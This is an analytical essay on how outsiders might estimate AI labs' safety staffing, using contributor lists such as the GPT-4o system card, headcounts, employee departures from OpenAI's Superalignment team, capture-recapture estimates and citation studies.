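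The Chinese lab DeepSeek lists its people by broad department. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) used "Research & Engineering," "Data Annotation" and "Business & Compliance," and *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) again separated research from business. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows the style of its predecessor, listing people by first name and marking anyone who has left the team with an asterisk. A safety researcher would presumably be listed under research and engineering, along with everyone who worked on making the model faster.

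### The sentence in the Gemini list

The first initials of the first 43 people in the Gemini 2.5 list spell "Gemini models can think and get back to you in a flash." The machine learning researcher David Ha pointed out the message, as Slashdot reports, and it is easy to check. The list begins with Gheorghe, Eric, Mike, Ice, Noveen and Inderjit, and the 43rd person is Helen Miller, who supplies the last letter of "flash." (Flash is also the name of one of the models.)

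Google must therefore have chosen the order of those 43 people at least partly for their initials. They may all have been important to the project, since a list of over 3,000 people has plenty of candidates for each letter, but their exact positions don't show who did more. Bibliographies will still credit the report to "Comanici et al.," and a study that assigns each paper to its first author would treat Gheorghe Comanici as the project's leader.

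The rest of the list has no obvious order either. It isn't alphabetical, and Hassabis is on the last page of names. In biology, the last author is usually the head of the laboratory, but here it is Arthur Conmy, who studies interpretability.

This doesn't affect a count of Google's papers, because the contributors all worked for Google, but it does affect any method that uses author position to estimate how much each person did. The universities' contribution statements and code logs support such methods for papers with a handful of authors, and it would be a mistake to apply the methods to a list like this one.

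### Counting the safety names in one report

The *GPT-4o System Card* is a good test case because it has a safety section and is short enough to count by hand. Excluding the outside testers and partners whom OpenAI thanks, it has 666 listings, where a listing is one name under one heading. Many people have several listings, so they cover only about 412 people. The count is approximate because some names are ambiguous. Phil Tillet and Philippe Tillet are almost certainly the same person, while two consecutive entries for Steve Lee could be two people or a mistake.

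A narrow definition of safety includes only the "Preparedness, Safety, Policy" section, which has four leads and 42 core contributors. A broad definition adds the 55 people under "System Card Contributions," since a system card is largely about a model's risks and safeguards. People listed more than once can also be counted in three reasonable ways.

| Method | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
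|---|---|---|
| Count every listing | 46 of 666, or 6.9% | 101 of 666, or 15.2% |
| Count each person once, as safety if they have any safety listing | 45 of 412, or 10.9% | 77 of 412, or 18.7% |
| Divide each person equally among their listings | 27.2 of 412, or 6.6% | 63.1 of 412, or 15.3% |

Counting each person once raises the narrow share by more than half, because it removes 254 repeat listings from the total but only one from the safety section, where Saachi Jain is listed as both audio safety lead and core contributor. This method also counts anyone with a safety listing as a full-time safety worker. Reimar Leike, for example, led the work on the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model to process, and was a core contributor to both the language work and safety. He counts as one safety worker under the second method and as one-third of a worker under the third method.

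Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Leike spent a third of his time on safety, as the third method assumes, though that method looks fairer. He could have spent a week on it or most of the year. Only 15 of the 45 people in the safety section appear nowhere else in the document. Another 12 appear elsewhere only for their work on the system card, and the remaining 18 also had some other role.

The definition matters even more than the method. The broad definition adds 32 people. Of these, 24 have no other listing, and many of them probably ran or wrote up safety tests. The other eight include a lawyer, two people from communications and the manager of the whole GPT-4o program. Also counting the five people under "Security and privacy" would bring the broad share to 19.9% of people.

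The denominator is also debatable, because OpenAI credits people for legal work, marketing, pricing and finance. The blog post that announced the model has 77 listed authors, compared with 46 safety listings. Counting only the sections on language, multimodal work, computing systems and safety leaves 409 listings and raises the narrow share of listings from 6.9% to 11.2%.

One contributor section can therefore support any figure from about 7% to 20%. These figures describe who received credit for one model, not OpenAI's true safety share. The Superalignment team's work has no section of its own, and the team's co-leader Jan Leike appears only under "Additional Leadership." The type of document probably matters too, since OpenAI would have had no reason to credit 55 people for writing a system card in a purely technical report on the same model.

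Nearly 100 outside red teamers tried to make the model misbehave before its release. Their work helped make the model safer, and OpenAI spent staff time organizing it, but any of them may have spent only a few hours testing. Adding them to the 45 people in the safety section would roughly triple the number of safety names and badly inflate an estimate of OpenAI's safety staff.

Headings can overlap more than they do here. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists 26 people under "Model safety" and 14 under "Refusals," but 13 people appear under both, so the 40 listings cover only 27 people. Its list of internal adversarial testers also includes two people twice.

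### What the missing membership rule hides

A name on most AI author and contributor lists could represent two years of work or one useful suggestion, whereas CMS requires its authors to have met a published minimum of membership and service.

Contributor lists are hard to compare across labs because labs differ in whom they include. Google counts operations staff as contributors to Gemini. DeepSeek's 2025 list includes data annotators. OpenAI names its marketing staff but thanks its recruiters and executive assistants only as a group. If two of these labs had identical workforces, their lists would still differ in length and in the share of people who work on safety.

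A change in the rule for who gets listed can also look like a change in staffing. Suppose 50 safety staff and 450 other people contribute to a lab's new model. If the lab lists them all, safety staff make up 10% of the names. For the next model, the same people contribute, but the lab lists only those who spent at least half their time on it. Only 20 of the safety staff qualify, because many of them split their time between current models and longer-term research, while 380 of the others qualify. The safety share of the list falls to 5%, even though nobody has changed jobs.

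Meta published a rule in its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models. Core contributors had worked on Llama 3 for at least two-thirds of the project's duration, and other contributors for at least a fifth. If a lab with this rule listed 30 core contributors and 50 others under safety, their combined involvement would be at least

30 × 2/3 + 50 × 1/5 = 30 times the length of the project.

For a one-year project, that would be 30 person-years, or less if some people worked on it part-time. A reader can't calculate even this rough minimum from a list without a rule.

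A definition of a contributor is less useful without a threshold. *Olmo 3* (Bhagia, Rangapur and colleagues, 2025), a report on models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, reserves the term "core contributors" for people who made "sustained, significant contributions," which at least excludes anyone who helped only briefly. It also groups people by their main roles, while acknowledging that the work crossed formal team boundaries. Kyle Lo, for instance, appears under model architecture, data and technical leadership. *K2-Horizon* (2026), another report on open models, underlines the leads of each workstream and also lists the same people in several groups. The underlining shows who was responsible for a task, but not how much time the leads or anyone else spent on it.

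Without a rule for who gets listed, a missing name is also hard to interpret. The person might have left the company, worked on a different model, fallen just short of the threshold or asked to stay off the list. The last possibility matters for safety and security staff, who may have more reason than most to avoid attention.

Even matching people across two lists can be difficult. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Seed1.8 Model Card*, from the Chinese company ByteDance, that some of the listed names are internal aliases. Their list also has two entries for Di Wu, and DeepSeek's list for V4.1-Flash has another. Name-matching software could merge three people into one, or falsely show someone moving between the companies. DeepSeek also lists some people only by their initials, which makes matching harder.

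### Signed safety papers

Research papers on safety usually have much shorter author lists, and their footnotes provide some of the information that the long lists lack. An asterisk may mark authors who contributed equally, and the last author is often a senior researcher who advised the others. Because of these conventions, counting papers by first author can be misleading.

For example, one of the posts that Finke's program missed, the 2025 study of how models can pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data, has eight authors. The first two contributed equally, are listed in random order, and both gave the Anthropic Fellows Program as their affiliation. Through this program, Anthropic pays outside researchers to work on safety projects for several months and gives them mentors. Of the other six authors, only Samuel Marks was on Anthropic's staff.

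Fractional counting gives Anthropic 1/8 of this paper if only its staff count, or 3/8 if the fellows count too. A strict first-author rule gives it the whole paper or nothing, depending on whether a fellowship counts as an Anthropic affiliation. Delaney and colleagues would credit Anthropic in either case if the paper was on the company's website. A method that gave half the credit to the first author would give that half to whichever of the two fellows came first in the random order.

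The best way to credit a lab for a paper depends on the kind of effort being measured. For example, two outside fellows might write a paper with a mentor at a lab. If the fellows work full-time for six months (about 1,040 hours each) and the mentor meets them for an hour a week (26 hours in total), lab staff do about 1% of the work. Fractional counting gives the lab a third of the paper, while a first-author rule gives it nothing, which is closer to its share of the hours.

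But if the lab paid the fellows and their computing bills, it funded the entire project, and a first-author rule would miss all of that spending. Other programs, such as MATS, are independent of the labs and pair junior researchers with experienced mentors. A lab employee may contribute only advice to a project there. Papers from the two kinds of program could have similar author lists, but the acknowledgments may show who paid.

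Leaving out such papers can also hide a lot of supervision. A researcher who mentors ten pairs of fellows in this way spends 260 hours, or more than six working weeks, and may not be first author on any paper. Google DeepMind researchers appear on many more safety papers at conferences than they lead, and papers like these probably explain part of the gap. Some of the rest comes from university collaborations in which the DeepMind authors may have done much more than advise.

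A fellow who joins the lab before their paper comes out may list the lab as their affiliation, even though they did the work during the fellowship. If they are the first author, a count based on first-author affiliation would then credit the paper to the lab, but would not have done so if the paper had come out a few months earlier.

An outsider can reduce these problems by also recording whether each paper's first author was an employee, a fellow or someone outside the lab, and whether the lab's own authors led the paper or advised on it. This takes little extra effort. Reporting lab-led papers separately from those that lab staff only supervised would be more informative than a single total.

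### What the lists do support

A contributor section is most safely read as a minimum count of the people who contributed. About 45 people at OpenAI are credited with work on GPT-4o that the company classed as preparedness, safety or policy. The list doesn't show whether each of them did substantial work, and other people may have contributed without credit. But it would be strong evidence against a claim that only ten people had worked on the model's safety.

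A minimum count of safety researchers is most useful when a lab discloses nothing else. Counting the names on a lab's safety papers from a single year, leaving out duplicates and people from outside the lab, gives a lower limit on how many of its people had worked on safety research. Combining several years could overstate the size of the current team by including people who have left.

The *GPT-4o System Card* also names different people as leads for safety, audio safety, preparedness and red-teaming. Naming a lead shows that somebody was responsible for the task, and gives a journalist or regulator a person to ask about it. It isn't evidence of a large team, since the lead could have been working mostly alone.

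Comparing lists over time can show when a company changed how it organizes its work. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* does not mention preparedness in its contributor section, while the GPT-4o list includes a preparedness lead. In between, OpenAI had set up a team with that name to assess catastrophic risks. An outsider could have learned from the heading alone that something new existed and roughly when it began.

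A missing heading is weaker evidence. The GPT-4 contributor list had two alignment co-leads and a section called "Reinforcement Learning & Alignment." Neither has a direct successor in the GPT-4o list, which probably puts much of the same kind of work under "post-training." OpenAI did lose its Superalignment team in 2024, but anyone who inferred this from the missing heading would have been right partly by luck.

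Individual names have the same weakness. Of the 26 people listed under "Model safety" for GPT-4, eight are in the safety section for GPT-4o, nine appear only in other parts of the document, and the remaining nine are missing. Their absence doesn't establish that OpenAI lost a third of a safety team within about a year and a half, because some of the nine could have spent that time on its other models. Finding out which of them left requires employment records.

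## What do hiring records, job titles and departures reveal?

Safety staff are hard to count even with employment records. Two recent headcounts of safety staff at the largest labs differ by a factor of more than four.

### Two headcounts

Stephen McAleese, who has surveyed the AI safety field twice, estimated in September 2025 that about 600 full-time equivalents were doing technical safety work. He put 40 of them at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, or 85 across the three labs.

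Six months later the columnist Parmy Olson used a much higher number to argue that the labs neglect safety. She wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Bloomberg, 2026) that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's online summary of the column, gives her count as roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at four labs, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. Mentat adds that she doesn't explain her method or define a safety role.

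| | McAleese | Olson |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | March 2026 |
| Labs | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | The same three and xAI |
| Who counts | Full-time technical safety and interpretability researchers | People working full-time on safety, undefined |
| Method | Team pages, LinkedIn and publications, then a guess | A "rough estimate" of staffing |
| Total | 85 | About 373 |

Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. Mentat mentions about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, but gives no figures for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It isn't clear whether these figures are Olson's. If they are, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 safety staff between them, compared with 70 in McAleese's count. The difference at OpenAI, 200 compared with his 15, would account for nearly two-thirds of the gap.

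Both OpenAI figures could be right. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that in August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, counted about 16 people there still working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work. That is close to McAleese's 15. OpenAI's contributor list for GPT-4o credits about 45 people with preparedness, safety or policy work on that model. The figure of 200 is plausible if it also includes people who monitor misuse, write usage policies and test products.

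McAleese's readers thought his numbers were too low. One believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and another asked how he had arrived at such small figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He replied that he had used the labs' research agendas and publications to count teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that he could have missed many employees who work on safety some of the time.

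A university researcher objected that the survey counts people at organizations that call themselves safety organizations. McAleese agreed, saying that he would not have counted, for example, someone who splits their time between ordinary model testing and new alignment methods. The survey also overcounted in places. One organization appeared twice in his list, and an employee of a Cambridge research center said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work.

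Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had all risen since his 2022 survey, and suggested the true current numbers might be 50–100% higher than his. McAleese answered that he had added organizations and changed his model. In 2022 he assumed each organization had grown steadily from one person, but in 2025 he assumed each had always been its current size, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it started. His 21% annual growth rate therefore comes entirely from organizations opening and closing, so it can't show whether any one lab's safety team grew.

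McAleese's count remains well below Olson's even after generous corrections. Doubling his 85 gives 170, adding the 20 governance staff he lists separately for OpenAI and Google DeepMind gives 190, and half a year of growth at 21% a year brings the total to about 209. Olson's count is still higher by more than 160 people, a gap that only a broader definition or a mistake can explain.

Neither count is a good check on estimates from papers. McAleese partly derived his figures from the labs' publications, so dividing a lab's papers by his headcount to get its publication rate would be somewhat circular. Olson's 3.4% is a share of all 11,000 employees, including salespeople, lawyers and others who do no research, so it doesn't measure safety's share of the research staff. If half of the employees did research, including all 373 safety staff, that share would be 6.8%.

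### What the records contain

Staff profiles, mostly on LinkedIn, give a person's employer, job title and dates of employment. Team pages list a group's members, although a lab may not update them when someone leaves. Job advertisements often describe the work in more detail than profiles do, and an outsider who saves a lab's careers page every month can see which teams are trying to hire.

US visa filings are a fourth source. Before an American employer can hire a foreign professional on an H-1B visa, it must file an application with the Department of Labor, which publishes the employer's name, the job title, the place of work and the wage. The wage is especially useful because profiles don't include it. But the filings cover only foreign workers, they seldom identify the team, and a certified application doesn't always lead to a hire.

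Profiles and team pages show who works at a lab, while job advertisements show whom it wants to hire. Advertisements alone don't show whether a team is growing. If one safety team of 50 advertises 20 jobs to expand, and another advertises 20 to replace 20 people who just quit, their careers pages will look the same.

### How economists count AI workers

The most careful use of such records comes from a study of ordinary companies. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) measured how much US companies invested in AI by the fraction of their employees who worked on it. The study used more than 180 million US job advertisements and about 535 million résumés from around the world, which covered roughly 64% of the US workforce in 2018.

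They first used the advertisements to learn which skills go together with AI. For each of about 15,000 skills, they calculated

AI-relatedness = advertisements asking for the skill that also mention a core AI field / all advertisements asking for the skill

The core fields were AI, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision. TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning, scored 0.9, and Microsoft Office scored 0.003. Babina and colleagues averaged the scores of the skills each advertisement listed, and classed it as an AI job if the average was above 0.1.

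They then searched the résumés for the 67 terms with the highest scores. A person counted as an AI worker in a given year if one of these terms appeared in their job title or description, in a patent from that year or the next two, or in a publication or award from that year or the next. By this measure, the share of AI workers at US public companies rose from 0.04% in 2007 to 0.29% in 2018.

Babina and colleagues checked the method by reading large samples of the jobs it had picked out and trying cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.15 instead of 0.1. They also found that companies whose share of AI workers grew tended to increase their R&D spending (a correlation of 0.27). As another check, they point out that the highest-scoring job titles, such as "Artificial Intelligence Engineer," are clearly AI jobs even though the method didn't use titles. This check is weaker than they suggest, because their formula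 does count an advertisement that mentions a core field only in its title.

The most relevant check for AI labs is whether résumés and job advertisements give similar results. Babina and colleagues ranked companies by their share of AI jobs in each source, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.27 in 2010 and 0.48 in 2018. After they adjusted for industry, company size and similar factors, the 2018 figure was 0.50. They call the two measures highly correlated. The correlation may be strong enough to show patterns across a couple of thousand companies, but it would not be enough to rank three labs reliably.

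An outsider could adapt the method to safety by replacing the core AI fields with terms such as "AI alignment," "interpretability" and "red-teaming." But averaging the skill scores could exclude safety jobs that also list many general skills. For example, suppose an advertisement lists interpretability, with a safety score of 0.6, and three programming skills that score 0.02 each. Its average is 0.165, so it counts as a safety job. If the lab adds four more programming skills with the same score, the average falls to 0.0925 and the job no longer counts.

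### Where the records fail

Job titles at AI labs often don't show who works on safety. Collin Burns is the first author of one of OpenAI's best-known safety papers, but his LinkedIn profile lists his later job at Anthropic as "member of technical staff," according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Many labs use this title for both researchers and engineers, whatever they work on. Babina's method could identify Burns through his publications. It would miss a colleague with the same title who had never published, and finding such people is the main reason to use employment records.

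Some people have no public profile, and others are slow to update theirs. After Leopold Aschenbrenner left OpenAI in 2024, several of his online profiles still listed the company as his employer, while his Twitter profile already called him "ex-superalignment." Pavel Izmailov, who also left OpenAI, first listed xAI as his next employer and later replaced it with Anthropic. Babina and colleagues collected their résumés in July 2021 but ignored everything after 2018, because late updates could have distorted the data for recent years. Waiting that long isn't practical when studying AI labs, because their staff can change so quickly. OpenAI grew from 770 to 1,700 employees between late 2023 and late 2024, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*.

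Job advertisements can overstate or understate hiring. Babina and colleagues point out that a company that can't fill its AI vacancies will seem to be investing more than it is. A lab could also leave a safety job open for a year because few people are qualified for it, or because the managers aren't trying very hard to fill it. But a lab may also hire five people through one advertisement, or recruit former fellows and friends of the team without advertising.

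Safety work inside product teams is probably the largest omission from counts based on job titles. A lab might have 40 people on its safety team and 200 product engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on safeguards, such as filters for dangerous requests. The engineers would contribute as much work as 20 full-time staff, or a third of the lab's safety effort, but none would have a safety title. A lab that moved its safety staff into product teams would seem to have cut them.

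### Estimating the people on neither list

Someone with two incomplete lists can estimate how many people are missing from both. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check what fraction of a second catch is marked.

Imagine that a lab's safety papers name 60 of its employees, that a search of job profiles finds 80 safety staff, and that 30 names are on both lists. The papers therefore name 30 of the 80 people with profiles, or 37.5%. If they also name 37.5% of the whole safety staff, the total is 60 / 0.375 = 160. In general,

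estimated total = people on the first list × people on the second list / people on both lists

The two lists contain 110 different people (60 + 80 − 30), so about 50 of the estimated 160 would be on neither. Even if all the method's assumptions hold, the true total could be from about 130 to 190 because of chance alone.

The most doubtful assumption is that people on one list are no more likely than their colleagues to be on the other. Researchers who publish also have good reason to keep a detailed profile, since both help them find their next job, while an engineer who maintains monitoring software may do neither. If the lab had 240 safety staff, two unrelated lists of 60 and 80 would share about 20 names (60 × 80 / 240). But if the same well-known people tend to appear on both, the overlap might be 30, and the formula would give 160 (60 × 80 / 30), which is 80 too few.

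Other errors make the estimate too high. If name-matching software misses six of the 30 shared names, the overlap falls to 24 and the estimate rises to 200. People who wrote one safety paper and then moved to product work also raise the estimate, because they lengthen the list of authors but won't appear among the safety profiles. An outsider can reduce both errors by using lists from the same period and checking the unmatched names by hand. After that, 160 is more likely to be too low than too high, and the 110 known names are a safer minimum.

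### Following the authors of one paper

Employment records can also show what happened to a particular team. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, December 2023) tested whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The paper was a project of OpenAI's Superalignment team, so its list of 12 authors shows who some of the company's safety researchers were at the time.

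At least seven of the 12 had left OpenAI by late August 2024. In May, Fortune (2024) wrote that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, had resigned, and that Aschenbrenner had already left, reportedly fired for leaking information. Izmailov's LinkedIn profile lists his job there as ending that month. In August, Goldman named Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu among those who had left.

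The other five are Bowen Baker, Leo Gao, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet and Manas Joglekar. These reports don't mention them, but that is weak evidence that they stayed, since journalists don't cover every researcher who changes jobs. The count also depends on when somebody checks. In May 2024 a commenter on *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* counted four departures among the same authors.

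The loss of seven of 12 authors in nine months isn't a turnover rate for OpenAI's safety staff, because co-authors work closely together and may follow a leader who quits. A fair test would also track the co-authors on a capabilities paper from the same month, to see whether safety researchers were leaving faster than everyone else.

At least three of the seven, Leike, Izmailov and Burns, later worked at Anthropic. Burns then left Anthropic too. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose him to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then picked someone else while he was still onboarding, as Mitchell reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

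### How many safety staff left OpenAI in 2024?

Kokotajlo's count covers more people than the paper does. He told Goldman that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI and only about 16 remained, a loss of about 47%. He had worked on governance there, so he knew the people involved better than most outsiders could. But both numbers are approximate, and he had quit in April 2024, before many of the departures.

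Later accounts made the loss sound larger or broader. Goldman's headline gave the loss as "nearly half" of the AGI safety staff. In October, Fortune (2024) wrote that OpenAI had lost around half of its "safety-focused staff," a description that could include people who work on current products. Obsolete, citing the August article, wrote that more than half of the employees focused on AGI safety had left.

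Kokotajlo also told Goldman that some of the remaining Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work. A count based on team names would have missed them.

Departing employees' statements can be more informative than the number of departures. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute," which suggests a shortage that a headcount would not have shown. But silence from others who left is weak evidence that they were satisfied. The post that collected Leike's statement also quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen OpenAI's exit agreement and said it forbade former employees from ever criticizing the company. After her report, OpenAI said it would not take away the equity of people who refused to sign.

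### Team closures and exits since then

When a lab closes a safety team, the members often stay at the company. OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and moved its staff to other teams, according to Fortune. In February 2026 it closed its Mission Alignment team after 16 months. All seven members moved to other jobs at the company, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a post on an anonymous website that is sharply critical of OpenAI.

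It's unclear whether those seven were safety staff. That post describes their job as making sure OpenAI's work benefits humanity. Another post on the same site, *The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller*, describes it as making models reliably follow human intent, which is much closer to alignment research. OpenAI called the closure a "routine reorganization." Whether the closure reduced safety effort depends on what the seven did next, which their job titles may not show.

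Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, announced his resignation on February 9, 2026 (Kara, 2026, *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety*). The newsletter Memorandum described his exit and two at OpenAI around the same time as safety-related departures. At OpenAI, the researcher Zoe Hitzig had resigned with an op-ed criticizing the company's advertising plans, and the company had dismissed a vice president of product policy after disagreements over a proposed "adult mode." A count limited to safety researchers might include only Sharma.

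The most widely read resignation of 2026 was Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic. He announced it on X in September, in a post that got 159 million views, according to Newton's *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026). Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, so his exit didn't reduce Anthropic's safety staff and, on paper, slightly raised safety's share of its research staff. David Robinson's departure from OpenAI was more clearly a loss of safety staff. He led transparency work on the company's safety team, and after quitting he argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

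### What replacement hiring hides

A list of departures can't show whether a team shrank, because new hires get much less attention. Few people announce a new job in the press, and a lab has little reason to publicize hiring a junior researcher. Howie Lempel, who compiled a list of safety-relevant people who had left OpenAI, warned that he hadn't tried to record new hires in the same way and that LinkedIn often gives a poor idea of what someone contributed.

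Kokotajlo's figures have the same gap, because they show only how many of the original 30 or so people remained, and Goldman's article doesn't give the number of AGI safety researchers OpenAI hired in the meantime. The team would have had about 21 people with five new hires and about 36 with 20, which is more than before, although it would have lost a lot of experience.

A safety researcher who leaves one lab may join another. *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* reports that Andrea Vallone, who led safety research at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic to work under Leike. A list of departures from all the labs would count her as a loss, even though her move didn't change the total number of safety researchers at the labs.

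Safety's share of staff can also fall without anyone leaving. If OpenAI had kept 30 AGI safety researchers while growing from 770 employees to 1,700, their share would have dropped from 3.9% to 1.8%. With 16 researchers, it would have been 0.9%. More than half of the drop from 3.9% to 0.9% would have come from hiring in the rest of the company, which a list of resignations would not show.

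## What do citation patterns reveal?

Citation counts measure how much attention papers receive. They would indicate effort only if papers that took more work usually attracted more citations. Researchers have tested computing hardware more directly than any other input, and its link to citations is weak. Citations could be better evidence of whether a lab uses its own safety research, but no study has yet checked this.

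### Who gets the citations

Strauss and colleagues took citation counts from Google Scholar for the generative AI papers in their study and counted citations fractionally, as they did papers. The table gives the results from their 2025 working paper. They published a peer-reviewed version with the same sample sizes in *IEEE Access* in 2026.

| Institution | Total citations | Mean citations per paper |
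|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 8,127 | 131 |
| Google DeepMind | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 11,973 | 32 |
| University of Washington | 13,010 | 30 |
| Stanford | 19,701 | 24 |
| UC Berkeley | 9,705 | 23 |
| MIT | 12,276 | 20 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 17,030 | 19 |
| New York University | 7,136 | 17 |
| All five companies | 119,845 | 78 |
| All six universities | 78,858 | 22 |

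In safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. But only Google DeepMind had published more safety papers than every university. Anthropic and OpenAI led in citations because their papers were cited more often on average.

The AI Disclosures Project's summary of the study, *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025), concludes that corporate labs now set the research agenda. Citations are reasonable evidence for that, but not for who did the most work. The companies' nine papers on medical topics had 1,239 citations and the universities' 53 had 880, although the universities probably spent more time on theirs.

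Strauss and colleagues also tested whether the companies' lead comes from their choice of topics. They used a regression to estimate a paper's chance of being among the most-cited 1%, given its topic and whether it came from a company or a university. The chance was at most 1–2% for university papers and up to around 9% for company papers, or about 4.5 times as high. Topic alone doesn't explain the lead. But the regression doesn't account for a paper's age or how well known its authors were. It also rests on few cases, since the top 1% of the 9,439 papers is only about 94 papers, spread over eight safety categories and everything else.

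### One missing paper

The study's data seems to lack OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a model built to follow instructions. A footnote in the study puts the paper at about 13,000 citations, all of which would be credited to OpenAI because every author worked there. The University of Washington received about as many citations for all 433 of its papers.

Adding the missing citations would raise OpenAI's total by 73%, to about 30,700, and its mean from 278 to about 480. It could also change which lab leads in safety citations, depending on how safety is defined. Strauss and colleagues count making AI systems helpful as part of alignment, so they would probably have classed InstructGPT as safety research. InstructGPT alone has more citations than all of Anthropic's research combined, so including it would put OpenAI well ahead of Anthropic. Under Dean and Larsen's narrower definition, OpenAI's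 safety total wouldn't change.

Citations vary more between papers than effort can. InstructGPT has about 590 times as many citations as the average university paper in the study. If that average paper took one researcher-year and citations were proportional to effort, InstructGPT would have taken about 590 researcher-years, or a full year's work from more than three-quarters of the 770 people OpenAI employed in late 2023, well after the paper came out.

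A lab's total or mean citation count can therefore depend mostly on one or two papers. The median is safer for comparing labs because a single highly cited paper barely affects it.

### Do papers that use more resources get more citations?

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, tested this for hardware. They searched 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences to find which graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run most AI research) each team reported using. They measured a paper's hardware as the number of GPUs in its largest setup multiplied by the chips' theoretical top speed.

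In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most hardware accounted for 84–90% of reported hardware but only 27–32% of citations. Of these papers, 14.5% were among the most-cited tenth for their conference and year, compared with 9.1% of the rest. After adjusting for year, conference, topic and team size, Chen and colleagues found that papers with ten times as much hardware ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations on average, and that hardware explained only an extra 0.4% of the variation in rank.

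The true link between compute and citations is probably somewhat stronger, because errors in measuring compute hide part of any real relationship. The same eight GPUs could have run for an afternoon or for months, and papers often misreport the number of GPUs itself. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, asked first authors what they had actually used. For the 140 papers where they could compare the answers with the text, 46% of first authors had used more GPUs than the paper indicated and 15% had used fewer.

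Hao and colleagues also found that institutions with more total computing power tended to produce more-cited papers. This is closer to a comparison of labs, but those institutions may also have better-known researchers, and the finding doesn't separate the effect of computing power from that of the researchers' reputations.

Both studies are about hardware, not staff time. Hao and colleagues' survey does give a sense of how much staff time a typical paper takes, since the median project had four contributors and lasted about four months.

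### Age, fame and usefulness

New papers have had little time to collect citations. If every paper gets ten a year, a lab that published 20 safety papers four years ago now has 800 citations, while a lab that published 40 last year has 400, despite having done twice the work. This affects Anthropic, which published nearly twice as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2024, by the Future of Life Institute's count. Most of the 2025 papers came too late to be included in Strauss and colleagues' data.

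Chen and colleagues accounted for the age of papers by ranking each one against others from the same year on the same topic, and by excluding papers published after 2023 from their citation analysis. That makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know about a lab's safety effort this year and can't wait three years for citations.

Famous institutions may also get more citations for similar work, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. Scientists can't read everything, so they pay more attention to names they know. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found that 12% of industry-funded papers at leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with no funding. But this could be because companies fund better or more popular research.

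A cleverer test compares papers that report the same discovery. In *Made in Academia*, Bikard (2018) found 39 cases in which university and industry teams had made nearly the same discovery at about the same time. He checked later patents for citations to the 90 resulting papers. Inventors were 23% less likely to cite a university paper than the industry paper on the same discovery.

Bikard found that the authors' status didn't seem to explain the gap. He argues that inventors take a company's name as a sign that a result will be useful in practice. His study isn't about AI, and people who write research papers may cite differently from people who file patents. Even if the effect carried over in full, a company's name would raise the universities' mean from 22 citations to about 29, far below the companies' 78.

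Usefulness probably explains more of the difference. Anyone who builds a chatbot has a reason to cite InstructGPT, but fewer people need a paper on how to audit one. In Strauss and colleagues' data, the companies' papers on audits, model documentation and standards averaged about 17 citations, although there were only seven. Citation totals therefore favor labs whose safety research also improves products. A lab that put the same effort into monitoring its own models for sabotage would probably get far fewer citations.

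### Does a lab use its own safety research?

Who cites a lab's safety papers may be more informative than how many people do. If the lab's own system cards cite them, the research has probably influenced how the lab tests or protects its models.

No study has yet measured how much of a lab's published safety research its system cards cite, but it wouldn't be hard. A researcher could list a lab's safety papers from the past two years and count how many are cited in its next system card. If one lab's card cites 12 of 20 papers and another's cites 2 of 20, the first lab seems to apply more of its published research to its products. The second lab might still be doing plenty of safety work. Its card might describe methods without citing papers, its testers might rely on unpublished tools, or its researchers might be studying risks from systems that don't exist yet. A lab could also cite its own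 papers mainly to advertise them.

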